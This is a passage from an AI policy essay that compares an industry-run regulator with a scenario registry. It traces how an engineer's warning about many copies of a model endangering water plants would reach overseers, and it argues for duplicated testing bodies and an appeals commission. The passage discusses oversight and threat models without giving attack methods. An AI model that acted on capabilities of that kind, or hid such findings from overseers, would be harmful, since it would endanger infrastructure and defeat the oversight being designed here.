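The penalties for breaking an agreement could include ending a partnership or going to court, which is a credible threat between separate firms. But two units of the same company can hardly sue each other, and their shared boss could rewrite the agreement just before an important release. A regulator could make these agreements much stronger by keeping a copy and questioning the people responsible when they failed to carry out a duty. Even Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, thinks it reasonable to hold specific decision-makers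 accountable and protect employees who raise safety concerns.

### One warning under two designs

Suppose that in the water-plant case, 20 days before the model's planned release, one of the company's engineers discovers what hundreds of copies can do together. The company's own programmers already use the model. The table shows how the engineer's warning would move through an industry-run regulator and through the registry. Neither proposal settles every detail, so the table is based on the assumptions that the regulator's reviews are already compulsory and that the company has filed a plan for this kind of danger.

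| | Industry-run regulator | Scenario Response Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears the warning? | The regulator, if its rules require companies to report new findings during a review | Whoever the company's plan names, such as the national cyber agency |
| Who decides? | The regulator decides whether the model can be released | The company decides whether its trigger has occurred, and the others then follow their own plans |
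| By when? | Within 20 days, before the release | Within the hours or days set in each plan |
| Who answers if nothing is done? | The regulator answers to the SEC, which answers to Congress | The company loses its bond, while agencies answer to their usual overseers |

The regulator could block the release even if the company disagreed. But the programmers could keep using the model in the meantime, and the proposal includes no way to warn the water companies. Under the registry, the cyber agency could warn them the same day, and they could switch their pumps to manual control. However, the company might decide that its trigger had not occurred, perhaps because it had written the trigger for a single copy of the model. If it kept the engineer's finding secret, nobody would know that it should lose its bond.

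The two designs would work better together. The company would have to send the finding to both the regulator and the cyber agency, and the regulator could declare that the trigger had occurred. The engineer would also need a protected way to contact the regulator directly if managers withheld the finding.

### What should stay duplicated

Giving the risk a single owner also creates a single point of failure. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Companies could also focus their lobbying on that body. Freeman and Rossi describe how a second agency can serve as a backup: when an offshore drilling regulator fails to enforce its safety standards, the Coast Guard may still catch the violation if it also inspects the rigs. In a reply to their article, Biber (2012) treats the choice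 between lumping decisions together and splitting them up as a permanent one.

A second body should test models with its own methods, but the owner should be able to stop a model without that body's consent. Requiring consent would give the second body a veto over stopping a model.

A separate body should also hear appeals. In American workplace safety, one agency writes and enforces the standards, and an independent commission hears employers' challenges. A similar commission for AI could have reviewed the order against Anthropic within days. An appeals commission doesn't help when a regulator does nothing, so Congress could also require the owner to publish a reply whenever the second testing body recommends stopping a model.
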